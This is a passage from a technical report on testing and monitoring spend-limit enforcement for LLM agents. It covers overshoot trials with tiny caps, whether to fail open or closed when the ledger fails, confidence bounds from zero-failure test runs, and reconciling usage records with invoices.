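Testing with a cap below the cost of one call makes it easy to see whether a system checks the limit only after spending. Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, reports trials that the company Orbyt Labs ran in September 2026 with a one-cent ceiling. The ceiling stopped runs only after their estimated usage had reached $0.478471 and $0.4000276, about 48 and 40 times the limit. Bartak says the records show that the mechanism stopped runs after they crossed the limit, although the trial's protocol had wrongly called it a reservation.

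A company reported these results from its own trials, and the dollar amounts are estimates of usage under a subscription, not invoices. Two runs can't establish how often such overshoots occur, but they disprove a claim that the ceiling was hard. An approver should therefore test the mechanism instead of trusting its name. With a $10.00 cap, an overshoot of the same dollar amount would have been under 5% of the cap and much easier to miss.

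However, a program that refuses every call also passes the small-cap test. Khan compared the Rust program with Ye and Tan's framework at a cap of $0.0054, with checks before each call. Both refused the first call in all 30 runs, so the comparison couldn't distinguish them. The approver should also ask for runs in which the program allows some calls and then refuses one.

### Whether to stop when the meter fails

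If only the usage record is missing, the program can charge the full reservation, as it does after a timeout, and continue. A ledger that the agent can't reach is harder to handle, because the program can't tell whether any money is left.

Stopping requests when a limit check fails can cause serious disruption. In June 2025, a fault in the system that checks customers' quotas caused a large outage at Google Cloud. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that new policy data contained blank fields, which made the checker crash repeatedly around the world. The faulty code had never run during its gradual release, because only a policy change of that kind would trigger it. According to a copy of Google's report published by Ventrata, the company promised to make the checker "fail open", so that requests continue when a check fails.

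Letting requests through unchecked suits Google better than an agent's developer. An unchecked request to Google mainly uses its own capacity, but a developer has to pay another company for each unchecked call. The group of agents that spends $2.85 a minute would spend $171 in an hour without a ledger. To enforce a hard limit, the program must therefore stop when the ledger is unavailable, unless the agent still holds a lease. A $0.50 lease would cover two more calls at their maximum cost, which the agent could perhaps use to save its work.

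The approver should ask for a demonstration with the ledger disconnected, because reading the configuration may not be enough. Nokia explains that in the prepaid telephone system, a failure setting sent by the credit server overrides the one stored on the client. The demonstration should also include a budget record with blank fields, because input of that kind brought down Google's checker.

### What zero failures prove

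Suppose each run has a probability *p* of exceeding the limit, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If 160 test runs finish without an overshoot, the 95% upper confidence bound on the overshoot rate is about 1.9%. If the true rate were higher, 160 clean runs in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. A company that starts 1,000 runs a day could still average up to about 19 overshoots a day without contradicting the test.

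*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces the rule to a one-sided limit, the version used here. A two-sided interval, as in the University of York's *single event*, replaces 5% with 2.5% and raises the bound for 160 runs to 2.3%.

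The calculation fails if the runs resemble one another. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a correction for this. If a test repeats each task *R* times and the correlation between runs of the same task is *ρ*, then

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*R* − 1)*ρ*).

One study ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.74 between repeat runs of the same problem. At that correlation, 30 repeats of one task carry about as much information as 1.3 independent runs. The study measured whether programs passed their tests, so a budget test needs its own estimate of the correlation. If no run fails the budget test, the pass/fail results don't vary and can't provide that estimate. The tester can instead use the ratio of actual to reserved cost, which does vary between runs.

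Repeated runs are most alike at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most likely token. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated clock and controlled randomness, 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result in every run at this setting. Long runs in less controlled conditions differ more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that one coding agent at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the same 500 tasks in each of ten attempts. Tiny numerical differences in how computers process a request can change an early token, after which the runs diverge.

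The tester should check how much repeated runs of a test differ. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes counting the distinct outcomes in ten runs of each scenario, and repeating the experiment at a higher temperature if the typical scenario has fewer than three. But it records each outcome only as success or failure, so no scenario can have more than two distinct outcomes, and the rule would require repeating every experiment. Counting distinct token totals would work better. Testing different tasks adds more information than repeating the same one, provided the tasks resemble the work the agent will do.

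No practical number of test runs can establish that a limit is never exceeded. To support a claim that it is exceeded in fewer than one in a million runs, a test would need about three million independent runs with no failures. The argument that a hard limit holds must therefore rest on the admission rule and its assumptions. Tests are useful for finding mistakes in the program or an assumption that doesn't hold.

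### How far Khan's evidence goes

Khan reports no overshoot in any of three sets of tests. The bounds in the table treat every run as independent.

| Evidence | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 382 live sessions | 0.8% | Some sessions never tested the cap |
| 160 live runs at four temperatures | 1.9% | Some runs were nearly identical |
| 2,628 simulated trials | 0.1% | They test only the arithmetic |

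The program refused some live sessions at the start and stopped some midway. In others, the agent finished by itself. Sessions in which the agent finished well below its cap shouldn't count towards the bound, because the agent would have done the same without the budget program.

Khan treats the temperature test as the main evidence because its runs are independent, but some of its 160 runs were at temperature 0. The test used two models and four temperatures. If the runs were divided evenly, 40 were at temperature 0 and might count as only two independent runs, one per model, which would raise the bound to 2.4%. If the 20 runs for each combination of model and temperature also repeated one task and were as closely correlated as those of Zhou and colleagues, the 160 runs would count as about 11, and the bound would be roughly 25%. The correlation is probably lower at high temperatures, so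 the right figure is likely between 2.4% and 25%.

The simulation drew its token counts from patterns fitted to 30 real runs. It can expose arithmetic errors, but it can't produce kinds of prompts that were missing from those runs. Khan describes it as a check of the arithmetic and doesn't count its trials as independent observations.

All of Khan's workloads were also retry loops, so the tests don't cover the failures from growing context or from images that appear in the catalogue of incidents. Khan names agents that retrieve documents as the most important workload to add.

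Khan proves the mathematical guarantee only for the abstract model and conjectures that it also holds for the compiled program. A fault in the compiler or in the software that schedules concurrent tasks could in principle break the limit even if the source code is correct. Khan estimates that proving the conjecture would take about 12 person-months. An approver would probably gain more from spending that effort on the estimator, which Khan considers a much more important dependency. Even a complete proof would assume that the provider counts and reports tokens as expected.

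### Checks after approval

Approval covers only the agent, model and prices used in the test. Any of these can change, so checking continues after approval, starting with reconciling the ledger with the provider's invoices.

Khan simulated the damage incomplete usage records could do without this check. The simulation used 1,000 pairs of reservations and actual costs from live calls. It divided the reported cost by a fixed factor and ran 1,000 sessions for each factor, with a cap of $0.02.

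| Real cost divided by reported cost | Sessions over the cap | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 666 | 13.9% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 137.9% | 172.0% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 354.4% | 395.4% |

The second row understates the possible overspending because the cap is so small. The program still requires a full reservation before each call, so it stops with a large share of a two-cent cap unspent, which offsets part of the error. With a $10.00 cap, the unspent share is small, so if the provider reported half the cost of each typical call, the example agent would make 137 calls and spend $19.52, or 95% more than its cap.

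Reconciliation limits this damage to roughly what the agent spends between two comparisons. In another simulation with a factor of 5, correcting the ledger after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the cap from 1,000 to 593 and the average excess from 138% to 22.9%. Few developers could reconcile that often because billing figures arrive late. They therefore also need the margin for late charges described earlier.

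The second check is to track the ratio of actual to reserved cost, which is $0.1425 / $0.24, or 0.59, for the typical call. A ratio above 1 is an overrun, and a single overrun shows that the estimate is not sound, so the developer should watch the highest ratio as well as the average. The developer should also calculate the ratio separately for input, where a gradual rise shows that the margin is running out. A sudden fall also needs investigation. For example, the ratio for the typical call would drop to 0.5 if the usage records stopped including output.

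Finally, the developer should recalibrate the estimator whenever the model, its price or its tokenizer changes. Khan warns that a provider can change the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, without notice, even during a session. Sending a small fixed set of difficult prompts every day would detect such a change within a day. If the provider's token count for any of them rises, the program should use a larger margin or stop admitting calls until somebody has repeated the first test.
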